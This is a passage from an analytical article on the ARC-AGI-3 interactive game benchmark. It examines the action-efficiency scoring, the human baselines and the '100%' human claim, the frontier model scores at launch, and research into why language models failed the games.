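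The most basic objection is that an action count may not measure intelligence. Some critics saw no reason why a machine should learn from as few attempts as a person if it can get the same result faster by making more. The paper responds that actions outside a computer game can, for example, waste energy, undo progress or cause physical danger. The Foundation also defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, which someone who judges intelligence only by results will not accept. The paper describes the choice of a single measure as "opinionated".

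Counting actions has a practical justification that does not depend on the definition. Systematic search programs like the one by Rudakov and colleagues would score well if only completed levels counted, but they score very low under RHAE because they have to try thousands of actions.

A low action count is still an imperfect sign of understanding. A player can guess correctly by luck, or recognise a rule from another game. A careful player may also lose points by taking extra actions to check a rule. The level weights reduce this last problem on early levels. In a six-level game, an AI that takes three times as many actions as the baseline on the first level loses only about four percentage points, so it can experiment there with little penalty. On the last level, it would lose about 25 points for doing the same, even if that level introduces a rule it has never seen.

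## What the tests on people found

The human baselines come from tests that the ARC Prize Foundation ran in San Francisco while its studio was still making the games. The Foundation could not rely on online players because they can repeat a game as often as they like. In the 2025 preview, it found that persistent players reduced their runs to the theoretical minimum number of moves.

### How the tests worked

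Members of the public came to a testing centre on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation had tested hundreds of people at a time, in rounds two to three months apart. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the smaller and more frequent sessions gave developers faster feedback. The developers could see which level players dropped out at, watch the recordings and fix the game.

A session lasted 90 minutes. Participants knew which controls were available but got no instructions for the games, and ARC Prize says nobody mentioned the Foundation or AI testing to them. They were prompted to finish after 20 minutes on a game, and the attempt ended after 30 minutes. Each person had one attempt per game. They could restart the current level but not return to a completed one.

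The Foundation paid each participant $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for every game they finished. On average, people tried about nine games. A few rushed through, abandoning the harder games to reach as many easy ones as possible. The Foundation thought they had misunderstood the payment scheme and excluded their sessions. But skipping hard games is a sensible way to collect more bonuses, so some of these people may have understood the scheme.

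The technical paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts, totaling 427.9 hours of play. An attempt counted only if it involved more than 30 actions and took less than 30 minutes. ARC Prize's post of 14 April 2026 gives 458 participants. The excluded attempts might account for the difference, but neither document explains it.

The paper also says that exactly ten people tried each game. This cannot be true of all 414 candidate games, because ten players each would make 4,140 attempts. It is also not exact for the public games, which had between 10 and 54 players each. Ten seems to have been the usual minimum for games that made it into the benchmark.

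The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes and the median unsuccessful one 5.9. At least half of the failures ended long before the 20-minute prompt, so most people who failed gave up rather than ran out of time. The results partly measure patience, and the bonus gave people a reason to move on.

### How many people finished

In April 2026, ARC Prize published recordings of 342 attempts at the 25 public games. According to ARC Prize's table, players finished the game in 145 of those attempts, or 42%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. The table below shows some of the easiest and hardest games, along with ls20, the game with the rotating shapes.

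| Game | Levels | Players | Finished every level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| su15 | 9 | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Many players who did not finish still got far. In bp35, only two people completed all nine levels, but four others completed eight. In su15, by contrast, three people finished and nobody else got past level 4. Across all the public games, players completed 1,614 levels, about 63% of what they would have completed if everyone had finished.

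These shares are rough because each game had so few players. If five out of ten people finish a game, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. The combined figure of 42% is more reliable, but it covers only the public games. The Foundation has not published recordings for the 110 hidden games.

### How many actions people needed

The paper compares three action counts for each level. The lowest is an estimate of how many actions a person needs if they already know the rules. The middle count is the fewest actions any tester needed on a first run, and the highest is the human baseline. The difference between the lowest and middle counts shows roughly how many actions even the best newcomer uses to learn the rules.

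On hard levels, the baseline can depend on very few people. The baselines for the last levels of bp35 and sp80 each come from two people, and two others might have needed far more or far fewer actions. The forum writer momom2 compared the baselines with the estimated minimums and similarly complained that the baselines were very noisy.

It is also unclear how hard people tried to limit their actions. The bonus rewarded finishing a game, however many actions it took. Yet the paper reports that some participants restarted a level after solving it to solve it more efficiently. That is surprising if people received the same information as AI systems, whose prompt does not mention action counts. In an online discussion at launch, one person who thought they had been a tester recalled instructions to keep the number of actions low. If only some participants were trying to do this, the baseline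 combines their results with those of people who weren't.

### How people worked out the games

The Foundation's recordings show what people did but not why, which the think-aloud study by Liu and colleagues helps to explain. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Participants had to finish a practice game within ten minutes before they could start, and then had up to an hour per game. The 144 completed playthroughs come from 64 people and do not provide a solve rate.

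These players took about 950 actions per game on average. Liu and colleagues used an AI model to classify the purpose of the actions and checked a sample by hand. About 47% of actions served a goal the player already had in mind, 9% served only to gather information, and 28% did both. When players wanted information, they were testing a specific idea about half the time. In another 41% of cases they just wanted to see what would happen. One player in the game lf52 saw some unfamiliar purple objects, clicked on them and then tried to make a green object jump over them.

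Even the successful players rarely saw the whole solution at once, and their plans often failed. The researchers counted 1,002 failed attempts to reach a goal or an intermediate step, about seven per playthrough, and players recovered from 916 of them. On another 57 occasions, a player did not know the level's goal. The recovery rate would probably be lower if the sample included people who gave up.

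Players also managed without understanding the rules precisely. In half of the playthroughs, the player described a rule only roughly. For example, one player of tu93 noticed that an enemy was following their path. They did not mention how far behind it moved, but knew enough to plan a detour to lure it away.

### What "humans score 100%" means

In the launch announcement by ARC Prize (2026), "Humans score 100%" means that at least two people independently finished each game in the benchmark, not that the average person finishes every game. The Foundation required this before considering a game for the benchmark, which contains 135 of the 414 candidates. The figure would therefore have been 100% whatever the testers' ability.

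No single person achieved the 100%, since each participant tried about nine games. A comparable figure for AI would be the share of games that at least two out of ten runs finish, however many actions they take.

A game can meet the requirement of two successes even if most people cannot finish it. If only one person in ten can finish a game, there is a 26% chance that at least two people in a group of ten will finish it. ARC Prize's *Task sp80*, the web page for one of the public games, lists "Humans" at 100%, although only two of the 12 testers finished it.

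Under RHAE, 100% also means matching the human baseline. That baseline is not an average person's score either, since ARC Prize describes it in its documentation as "typical proficient human performance".

ARC-AGI-2 had the same problem, because the Foundation selected its puzzles by the same two-person rule. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates that, on average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each semi-private puzzle solved it. The average participant therefore solved at most 53% of the puzzles they tried.

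momom2 calls the comparison between 100% for people and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. That goes too far. The Foundation stated its selection rule in the paper and published the recordings that reveal how often people failed. But the headline is misleading, because many readers will take the 100% as a typical person's result.

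ARC Prize has since chosen its words more carefully. Its April post says that at least two people, and typically five or more, beat each game, out of a "small uncontrolled panel" of about ten. The same post calls the research a "controlled study". Both can be correct, because the Foundation controlled the testing conditions but did not balance the group of testers. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* said that humans "can solve" 100% of the games. Its summary also says that the model used fewer actions than "the median tested human" on 96% of levels, although the comparison is with the median person who completed the level.

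### What the average tester would score

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. The article gave this estimate alongside results for OpenAI's own model on the public games.

OpenAI says it based the estimate on official gameplay logs but does not show the calculation. The obvious method is to score every recorded attempt, including unfinished ones, like an AI run and take the average. OpenAI would still have had to choose between averaging over all attempts and averaging within each game first. The choice matters because 54 of the 342 attempts were at one game, lp85. The solve rate, for example, is 42% averaged over all attempts and 45% averaged by game first.

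A rough check against ARC Prize's table suggests that an average of 48% is plausible. Under the cap on game scores, someone who completed eight of the nine levels of bp35, for example, can get at most 80%. Applying the cap to every attempt and averaging game by game shows that the average tester could have scored at most 59% to 64%, even with extremely efficient play. The exact limit is unknown because the table lists only the ten best results for each game. Wasted actions would have lowered the average further.

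momom2 had earlier arrived at a range of 40% to 80% by reading values off the paper's graphs with the help of an AI model. OpenAI's estimate falls within it, but the ceiling rules out the upper part of the range for the public games.

ARC Prize does not seem to have responded to the 48% estimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes the Foundation and Chollet responding to OpenAI's article, but they discuss which software settings make a fair test and do not dispute the estimate.

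OpenAI had an interest in a low human score because it makes its model look closer to people, while the Foundation had an interest in a high one. The Foundation's own data support OpenAI on this point. But 48% is not a suitable comparison for scores on the official leaderboard, which uses hidden games. Those games are harder, so the average tester would probably score lower on them. The average also hides large differences between people. On most public games, some players finished while others got stuck in the first few levels, so a score near 48% is not necessarily typical.

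### Whom the testers represent

The study is strong evidence that people can learn these games without training on them. At least two people finished each game on their first attempt, usually within minutes, and the random-play checks make it very unlikely that they did so by luck.

The tests are much weaker evidence of how the general population would do. All the testers could come to a centre in San Francisco and had 90 minutes to spare on a weekday. ARC Prize says they varied in age, education, income and line of work, and that it did not select them for their skill at puzzles. Chollet told critics at launch that a large fraction were unemployed or underemployed. The group may still not have been representative, and neither the paper nor the April post gives solve rates by age or education.

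The results may overstate how well the average person would do, because people who volunteer for such a study may be better at games than most and the Foundation left out low-effort sessions and very short attempts. But they may also understate it, because many participants gave up after a few minutes and might have finished with more time or a larger reward.

Participants played about nine games in a row. Each game was new to them, but after the first few they knew that level 1 was a tutorial and that later levels would add rules. A model that starts every game afresh does not have this advantage. Comparing people's first game with their last would show how much it helped.

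The Foundation also does not report how much experience its testers had with video games. "Untrained" means only that they had not practised these particular games, so an experienced video game player would count as untrained.

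## What frontier models scored at launch

For the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and xAI's Grok 4.20 on the 55 semi-private games. It ran Opus 4.6 at its "Max" reasoning setting and GPT-5.4 at "High".

### How the Foundation ran the tests

The Foundation wanted each model to be in the position of a person entering the testing centre for the first time. Every model received the same short system prompt, the instructions a model gets before its task. The prompt printed in *ARC-AGI-3* begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest only explains how to reply. The model must name the exact action it wants to take, the game executes the last action in the reply, and the model gets its whole reply back on the next turn.

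Under that last rule, the model's replies served as its memory. To retain a game rule it had worked out or a plan it had made, the model had to write it in its reply.

On each turn, the model received the grid as 4,096 numbers. The Foundation supplied no tools, such as a way to run code. However, it could not see what happened on the companies' servers, where, according to the paper, a model might have used its provider's own tools. A model that reached five times the human action count on a level had to stop.

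The Foundation described this as testing without a harness, although some software has to pass the grids and moves between the model and the game. In its current testing policy, the Foundation calls a very similar arrangement the Standard harness.

### What a run cost

The launch runs cost less than the paper's estimate of tens of thousands of dollars for a full evaluation. A copy of the launch leaderboard that circulated online lists about $2,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, $3,800 for Grok 4.20, $5,200 for GPT-5.4 and $8,900 for Opus 4.6. That is roughly $40 to $160 per game. The Foundation paid human testers about $13 to $21 per game, including the bonus for finishing.

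The Foundation also set a limit of $10,000 per run. According to *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of a launch-day interview with Mike Knoop, the limit was meant to stop companies from buying a high score with computing power. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* restricts it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Opus 4.6 already cost nearly that much. The Foundation has since become more flexible, and in September 2026 it published results for two runs of GPT-6 Astra that cost $19,000 and $26,000.

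### Two sets of scores

The Foundation has published two different sets of results for the same four models. The first, which The Decoder reported, is from the March version of the technical paper, and the second is from the April revision.

| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 (High) | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) | 0.25% | 0.50% |
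| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first, and GPT-5.4 from second to third. The scoring revision of 14 April cannot fully explain these changes, because GPT-5.4's score fell. If the Foundation had rescored the same runs against the same human results, each model's score could only have risen or stayed the same. The new baseline for a level is never lower than the old one, since the upper-median player never ranks above second place, and the cap on level scores also went up.

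Rounding does not explain the fall either, because the April figures seem to be rounded to one decimal place and 0.26% would round to 0.3%. Grok's result is also hard to explain by rescoring, because a model that completed no levels scores zero under both sets of rules.

The Foundation probably ran the models again, changed some of the hidden games, or did both. ARC Prize's release notes show that it replaced several public games with new versions on the day it changed the scoring, so it may have updated hidden games too. The revised paper still presents its figures as the scores "at release".

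ARC Prize said the revision added about half a percentage point to AI scores, but the largest increase among these four models was a quarter of a point.

The 0.26% in ARC Prize's launch announcement was very probably the best score on the leaderboard that day. It matches GPT-5.4's score in March, and the copy of the launch leaderboard has GPT-5.4 first with 0.3%, ahead of Gemini and Opus with 0.2% each. The paper had a different result for Gemini, which was higher than GPT-5.4's. The 0.26% is not the average of the four models, which was 0.22%.

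TBPN Digest's summary of Knoop's interview provides some support for this, since it puts Gemini at 0.2 to 0.3%. But the summary is not reliable. It also lists a score of 3.4% for OpenAI's o3, which is not in either version of the paper's table.

### What 0.37% means in play

A score of 0.37% over 55 games equals full credit for about 0.2 of one game. In a six-level game, the shortest the design rules allow, the first level is worth 1/21 of the game's score, or 4.8%. If all the hidden games have six levels, a model would score 0.37% by completing only the first level in about four games, as efficiently as a person.

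Longer games give less credit for the first level. The public games have 183 levels, or about seven per game, and the first level is worth 3.5% of a game's score on average. If the hidden games are similar in length, a score of 0.37% equals the credit for about six first levels.

Both figures assume that the model played at human pace. A slower model would have to complete many more levels to get the same score:

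| Actions compared with the baseline | First levels needed for 0.37% |
|---|---|
| the same number | 4 to 6 |
| 1.5 times as many | 10 to 13 |
| 2 times as many | 17 to 23 |
| 3 times as many | 38 to 52 |

Gemini's score alone does not prove that it got stuck on most first levels. It could have completed nearly all 55 first levels with about three times as many actions as a person, or it could have completed levels in very few games. Completing two levels of one six-level game and the first level of another, with as many actions as a person, is enough for 0.35%.

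The published results cannot settle this for the hidden games. According to a Stanford University data page, also titled *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize publishes results for individual games in the public set but only totals for the other two sets.

The results on the public games suggest that the models completed few levels, at a reasonable pace, rather than many levels slowly. One reader who reviewed them at launch found that Opus 4.6 had a few scores below 3%, Gemini had two scores above zero, and GPT-5.4 and Grok scored zero on every game. Completing even one level within the action limit earns at least a small fraction of a percent for that game, so a zero normally means that the model never got past the first level.

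A second reader described one of the recordings. The model completed the first level in 24 actions, then took about 190 more on the next level without completing it before the run stopped. It scored 2.8% for the game. That is 1/36, which is exactly what the first level of an eight-level game is worth at human pace. (The reader counted nine levels, but then the first level would be worth only 2.2%.)

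Luck probably does not explain Gemini's score. A random player beats the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts. If the first levels of the hidden games are about as hard to beat by chance, a random player would complete fewer than one of them in a typical run, even with several restarts. But Grok's April score of 0.10% corresponds to only one or two first levels, which is too few to rule out luck.

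### Why the ranking means little

The four models completed so few levels that their order is close to arbitrary. A model that completes five levels in one run could easily complete three or seven in the next. In March, GPT-5.4 was 0.01 percentage points ahead of Opus 4.6, and a model can lose that much by taking 6% more actions than the baseline on the first level of one game. Gemini led GPT-5.4 by 0.11 points, which is equivalent to completing the first level of only one or two more games at human pace.

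GPT-5.4's results show the same problem. It apparently completed no levels in the 25 public games, which are supposed to be easier, yet it scored 0.26% on the hidden ones. If it completed the first level in three or four of the 55 hidden games, it would have roughly a one in five chance of completing none in 25 equally hard games.

Newer models did not clearly do better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both on the semi-private set. Opus 4.7 scored lower than its predecessor had in either version of the paper. The difference could again come from a few first levels, so it is not good evidence that Opus 4.7 was worse at such games.

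The launch scores are much better evidence of what the models had in common than of how they differed. Leading models from four companies, all tested in the same way, made almost no progress in games that some untrained people could finish. The noise in the scores is far too small to explain the gap between the models and those people.

The effect of the setup cannot be determined from these scores, because all four models had the same prompt, number grids and limited memory. The paper reports that software built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but did not help on another game. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize. Astra is a much stronger model, so its results do not establish what the launch models would have scored with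 better memory.

### How people read the result

Much of the press coverage treated the scores as proof of a basic weakness in AI. Fast Company ran an exclusive story on launch day, and according to the excerpt in QOSHE's *This new benchmark could expose AI’s biggest weakness* (2026), even top systems struggle with novel problems. Harvey went further in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, predicting that the models that eventually succeed will be "a different kind of smart" and that today's models will always need expensive human guidance through training.

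The headline of Harvey's article overstates the result, since the Foundation had tested only four models and another kind of AI had done better on these games. In the 2025 preview, a small program that learned which moves changed the screen scored 12.58% on the hidden games, although under more lenient scoring rules.

Knoop offered a more specific interpretation in his interview, dividing an AI agent's work into two halves. In the first, the agent recognises its situation and carries out a strategy it already knows. In the second, it explores, finds a goal and comes up with its own strategy. He said that recent models had improved at the first half but that the second remained a major bottleneck.

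The launch scores are consistent with this view but do not establish it. A model that fails the first level may have misread the grid or lost track of its earlier moves, and both problems belong to the first half.

In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, the game developer Lukas Donkers said that solving the benchmark would not prove that AGI exists, but that as long as it remained unsolved, "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI." The second claim holds only if the test gives a capable system a fair chance to show what it can do, which the sceptics disputed.

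Critics objected that people see a picture while models receive thousands of numbers, and argued that human testers would also do badly if they had to play from lists of numbers. The Foundation replies that Opus 4.6 could not have scored 97.1% in the Duke experiment if the format made the games unplayable. That is a good reply to the claim that models cannot read the grids at all, but the format could still make the games harder, particularly for a model without software to help it process the numbers.

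Other critics focused on the comparison with people. The X user scaling01 estimated that under the launch rules, a typical tester would score about 27% and a weak one about 3%. These were rough guesses based on assumed solve rates and action counts, and they ignored the level weights. Even so, the estimate for a weak tester is about eight times Gemini's score. With the human figure corrected, the gap is much smaller than the one between 100% and 0.26%, but it is still large.

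The forum writer momom2 mainly criticized the metric but also objected to the ban on custom harnesses, comparing it to forbidding models to write out their reasoning on ARC-AGI-1. momom2 also predicted that the games would become "pretty trivial" once developers trained models to build their own aids at the start of a task. GPT-6 Astra's later performance partly supports this prediction. ARC Prize reports that the model wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact shorthand, and it scored 62.7% with the setup that gave it little besides its own notes.

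## Why language models failed, judged from their play

The launch scores do not explain why the models did so badly, so researchers have looked for reasons in recordings of their play. ARC Prize stores every move of a run with the reasoning text that the model returns, so a reader can follow what the model tried and how it justified each move. This evidence is observational, because researchers look for causes in finished games and do not change anything to test whether the result would have been different.

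### ARC Prize's analysis of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, ARC Prize published an analysis of 160 runs on the public games by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Both models had scored below 0.5% on the hidden games. ARC Prize staff first wrote down a correct strategy for each game. They then used the AI coding tools Codex and Claude Code to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, looked for patterns across games and models, and checked the findings by hand.

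They describe three types of failure. In the most common one, a model identified what a move did but did not form a usable rule from it. In cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and then apply paint to recreate a target picture. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth step, and had seen another key apply the paint by its sixth. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

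In the second type of failure, a model mistook the game for one it knew from its training data. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the game with the rotating shapes, as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It also scored zero. In other runs, models brought up Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. They based a theory of the whole game on a slight visual resemblance, and wasted actions on moves that only made sense in the other game.

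The third type of failure is completing a level without learning how the game works. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleports the character. The theory was wrong, but acting on it was enough to complete the level. The second level required the player to match shapes and push objects. Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

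ARC Prize gives Opus 4.7's run on ar25 as another example of the third type, but it fits less well. Opus correctly recognised by step 4 that movement in this game is mirrored. On the second level it discovered, at step 227, that the mirror axis can move, and only then began inventing rules about punching holes. Recognising the mirroring early also did not make its play efficient. It scored 0.15% for the game, which for a game with six to ten levels means it needed at least about three and a half times as many actions as the human baseline on level 1.

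ARC Prize says the two models differed in how they compressed many observations into a short theory. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory, often a wrong one, and acted on it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but did not commit to any. In the game ar25, it identified the mirror effect but then went on to suggest Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

The evidence on GPT-5.5 is weaker because it returned no reasoning text in the standard tests. ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" meant to get it to describe how it interpreted the game. A model that has to describe an unfamiliar screen may name familiar games more often than it otherwise would, so the setup could explain part of the contrast with Opus 4.7. ARC Prize also does not report how many of the 160 runs showed each type of failure.

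### Six explanations and what they predict

Other researchers have proposed further causes. Together with ARC Prize's three types, they give six explanations, each with its own prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model misreads the grid | It plays much better when it gets the same scene as a picture or a description |
| It forces the game into a familiar one | Failed runs contain more, or more persistent, comparisons with known games than successful runs |
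| It sees local effects but forms no general rule | It can say what a move does but cannot plan with it, and improves greatly if someone explains the rules |
| It cannot guess the goal | It improves greatly if someone tells it the goal alone |
| It completes a level without learning the rule | It fails on the first level where its wrong theory no longer works |
| It loses track of earlier findings | It does worse as a run gets longer, and repeats ideas it has already ruled out |

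These explanations can overlap. For example, a model that misreads the grid will probably have trouble finding the rules too.

### Whether the models could read the grid

Banwait argues that perception is the main obstacle. In October 2026 he gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several formats. When the grid was given as numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. It finished in 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and in 12 with a picture and a description of the objects, which is close to the human baseline of about 10. Banwait describes this as a single trial on a single level, so it is unclear why two of the results are ranges.

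Banwait then tried a harder level of ls20. The model failed with screenshots alone, but finished in six actions once he added a briefing. He concludes that the model could already plan and had only misperceived the level. But the briefing also explained the rules, so the model may have seen the level correctly and failed to work out the rules.

Banwait also blames perception for 72% of the points that his AI player lost in one run on the public games. That 72% is the share of lost points that came from levels the player did not complete. He based the diagnosis on his reading of the logs, and he counts wrong beliefs about the rules as errors of perception. In that run, he had switched off the detailed scene descriptions and annotated maps he designed to help the model see. The player scored 59.4% without them and 63.5% in another run with them. That is a small gain if perception was the main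 problem.

Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for the perception explanation in *DiG-bench*. They translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored at most 0.4% at launch, won all five in about as many steps as people. However, their software also preserved the model's reasoning between moves, unlike the Foundation's. Translating a game also requires deciding which features matter, which can give away part of the solution.

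*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in mazes built for the study to separate causes of failure. Three models succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when given both a picture of the maze and a text description, but in only 5 with the picture alone.

The number format probably made the games considerably harder for the models, but it was not the only obstacle. The Duke experiment described in *ARC-AGI-3* showed that a model can play at least one game well in that format. ARC Prize's logs also include failures that misreading cannot explain. In cd82, for example, Opus 4.7 failed even though it correctly recognised what both keys did.

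### Finding the rules and the goal

Battleday and colleagues also tested whether models fail because the rules are hidden. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 text games in their own benchmark, which conceals both rules and goals. It won 69 when the researchers gave it a short description of the rules and the winning condition, without strategy advice. The obstacle in these games was clearly discovering the rules and goals, not planning.

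Guruprasad and colleagues got the opposite result in their mazes, where explaining how keys, doors and switches work did not help. The models solved 25 of 45 attempts with the explanation and 27 without it. What holds a model back therefore depends on the environment. In the text games, which are easy to read, the obstacle is the obscure rules. The mazes have simple rules but are hard to read. ARC-AGI-3 games have unknown rules and are also hard to read for a model that receives numbers, so neither result applies directly to them.

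The text-game experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing the rules from that of knowing the goal, because the model received both. *Twin* (2026), which describes an AI system for ARC-AGI-3, argues that the goal is the harder part. A player can check a guess about the rules against the next screen after every move, but can test a guess about the goal only by reaching the exact situation that is supposed to win and seeing whether the level ends.

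The logs provide some support for this. On levels where Banwait's player got stuck, it restated its goal a median of eight times, compared with once on levels it completed. In vc33, it declared the game unsolvable after 739 actions and then took another 1,240. But getting stuck could also have caused the restatements, because a player who is stuck for any reason will start to doubt the goal.

Successful players were also often unsure of the goal. In the 119 successful model runs that Liu and colleagues examined, the model had not identified the goal on 83 occasions, but on 79 of these it had at least one candidate. People had a candidate on 36 of 57 such occasions. Not knowing the goal seems to do little harm as long as the player has a specific guess to test.

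### Wrong theories that persist

Comparisons with familiar games are not always harmful. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) argues that a model's knowledge of arcade games makes efficient play possible when it fits the game, but when it doesn't fit, each further action reinforces the wrong interpretation. Liu and colleagues' data are consistent with the first claim, since some successful model runs also contained such comparisons. To show that the comparisons cause failure, ARC Prize would have to measure how often they occur in both failed and successful runs.

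A model can be wrong about a game's rules several times and still win. Liu and colleagues counted 593 false conclusions about rules in the models' 119 successful runs, or about five per run. The models later corrected 451 of them (76%). In the 144 human playthroughs, the researchers counted only 15, of which players corrected 11. They caution that this difference in number may mean little, because models write down their beliefs as explicit claims while people leave much unsaid.

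Whether a model notices that its theory is wrong may matter more. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that committing too early to one wrong theory may explain why its system handled some games well and failed almost completely at others. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ls20, where its system assumed that the objects that refill the supply of moves work more than once. A version without automatic checks of its predictions continued for 42 actions after the first contradiction, went back to a used-up object and ran out of moves.

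People seem to explore more openly than language models. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 41% of people's information-seeking actions weren't guided by a specific idea, compared with 11% of the models'. Models may therefore be more likely to see only what their theory leads them to expect. However, the researchers classified another 36% of the models' information-seeking actions, and almost none of people's, as a mixture of types, so the true difference could be much smaller.

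### What models carry from one level to the next

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes the same problem that ARC Prize found in ka59. An early version of the paper's system completed the first level of wa30 on the theory that the game was about pushing boxes, then failed the second level because it kept to that theory.

They then studied seven runs of a later system that kept its knowledge in files, as programs and notes, which let them trace individual beliefs across 689 transitions between levels. The most damaging error was a belief that was true on one level and false on the next. In m0r0, for example, the left and right controls reverse between levels 4 and 5 and again before level 6. All three runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into level 5. Two then rewrote their programs to make the direction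 a setting chosen anew on each level. The third only changed the value and made the same mistake on level 6.

Another weakness of the written notes was that the system added corrections but never deleted the original claims. In wa30, it first described the player as two cells in size, then "corrected" this to one cell, and changed it back 80 actions later. In the same run, it made the mistake in m0r0 twice, yet it completed all 183 public levels. Outdated beliefs wasted actions but did not stop it from winning, because it could always check them against a complete log of the game.

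The models in ARC Prize's tests had no such log. OpenAI examined the play of its own GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and at first shared ARC Prize's impression that the model was not very bright. It then concluded that much of the confusion came from the software. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to reinterpret the game each time from past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score roughly tripled.

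That limit of 175,000 characters leaves room for at most 42 grids, because each grid has 4,096 cells and each cell takes at least one character. If the runs that ARC Prize analysed in May had the same limit, Opus 4.7 could no longer see the opening of ar25 when it discovered the movable axis at step 227. Losing those early steps may therefore have contributed to its confusion in that game. Memory loss is a less likely explanation for cd82, where the two observations that Opus failed to combine were only two steps apart, although the loss of its private reasoning could still have contributed.

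*When the harness decides success* (2026) proposes a more precise version of the memory explanation. A model that forgets a fact should lose the game if it cannot observe the fact again, and should otherwise only need extra effort. In ARC-AGI-3, a model can usually still see the positions of objects on the screen, but not the outcome of an earlier experiment, and repeating the experiment uses up actions.

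### The argument about knowledge and feedback

The Foundation sees the failures as part of a broader limit. According to Chollet and colleagues, reasoning models are reliable only in fields that their training data covers well and where answers can be checked. They cite AI results from 2025 at the level of a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score in a leading programming contest. They argue that people do not depend on knowledge of a field in the same way. On this view, ARC-AGI-3 should be difficult because every game is new and the only explicit feedback is that a level has ended.

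Some of the evidence fits the Foundation's argument well. OpenAI found it puzzling that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The argument explains the contrast, since mathematics has a vast literature and proofs that can be checked.

Results from the mazes of Guruprasad and colleagues suggest the same explanation. In their main test, models opened 15 doors with keys, which are familiar from many games and match their doors in colour. They failed all 105 attempts that involved a switch and a gate, although in 38 they stood on a working switch and needed only one command to open the gate. However, the models received only pictures in this test, the format in which they had done worst, so they may not have recognised the switches.

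The successes that Chollet and colleagues list all come from fields that meet both conditions. This suggests that the conditions are enough for success, but it cannot show that models fail without them. The first condition is also hard to test, because nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly what the training data cover. Whenever a model succeeds at something new, a defender of the argument can say that the data must have covered it.

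The second condition is also less of a problem in ARC-AGI-3 than the Foundation suggests. Because the games are deterministic, a model can predict the next screen after every move and check whether it was right. Zeng and colleagues built their system around such checks, and it completed every public game with two of the models they tested. They conclude that frontier models "do not lack the ability to understand unfamiliar environments" but need the right software to use that ability. In response to results like this, the Foundation argues that the software contains human ideas about how to approach the games, so part of the credit belongs to its designers.

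The contrast with people may be exaggerated too. People may depend less on specialised knowledge than models do, but some players in the think-aloud study also drew on other games they knew, and everyone brings Core Knowledge to these games.

### How GPT-6 Astra's notes differ

In September 2026, ARC Prize described the logs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than earlier models even with the Standard harness. Astra used the notes it carried from turn to turn to build a compact world model. It recorded objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented as it played.

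In s5i5, for example, the player changes the lengths of coloured parts. Astra wrote the plan `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 are colour numbers. Another note listed which cell to click for each operation. In wa30, Astra wrote `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, which gives the turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything, and which way the player is facing. This note suggests that the player carries objects in wa30, which the early system of Wu and colleagues took to be about pushing boxes.

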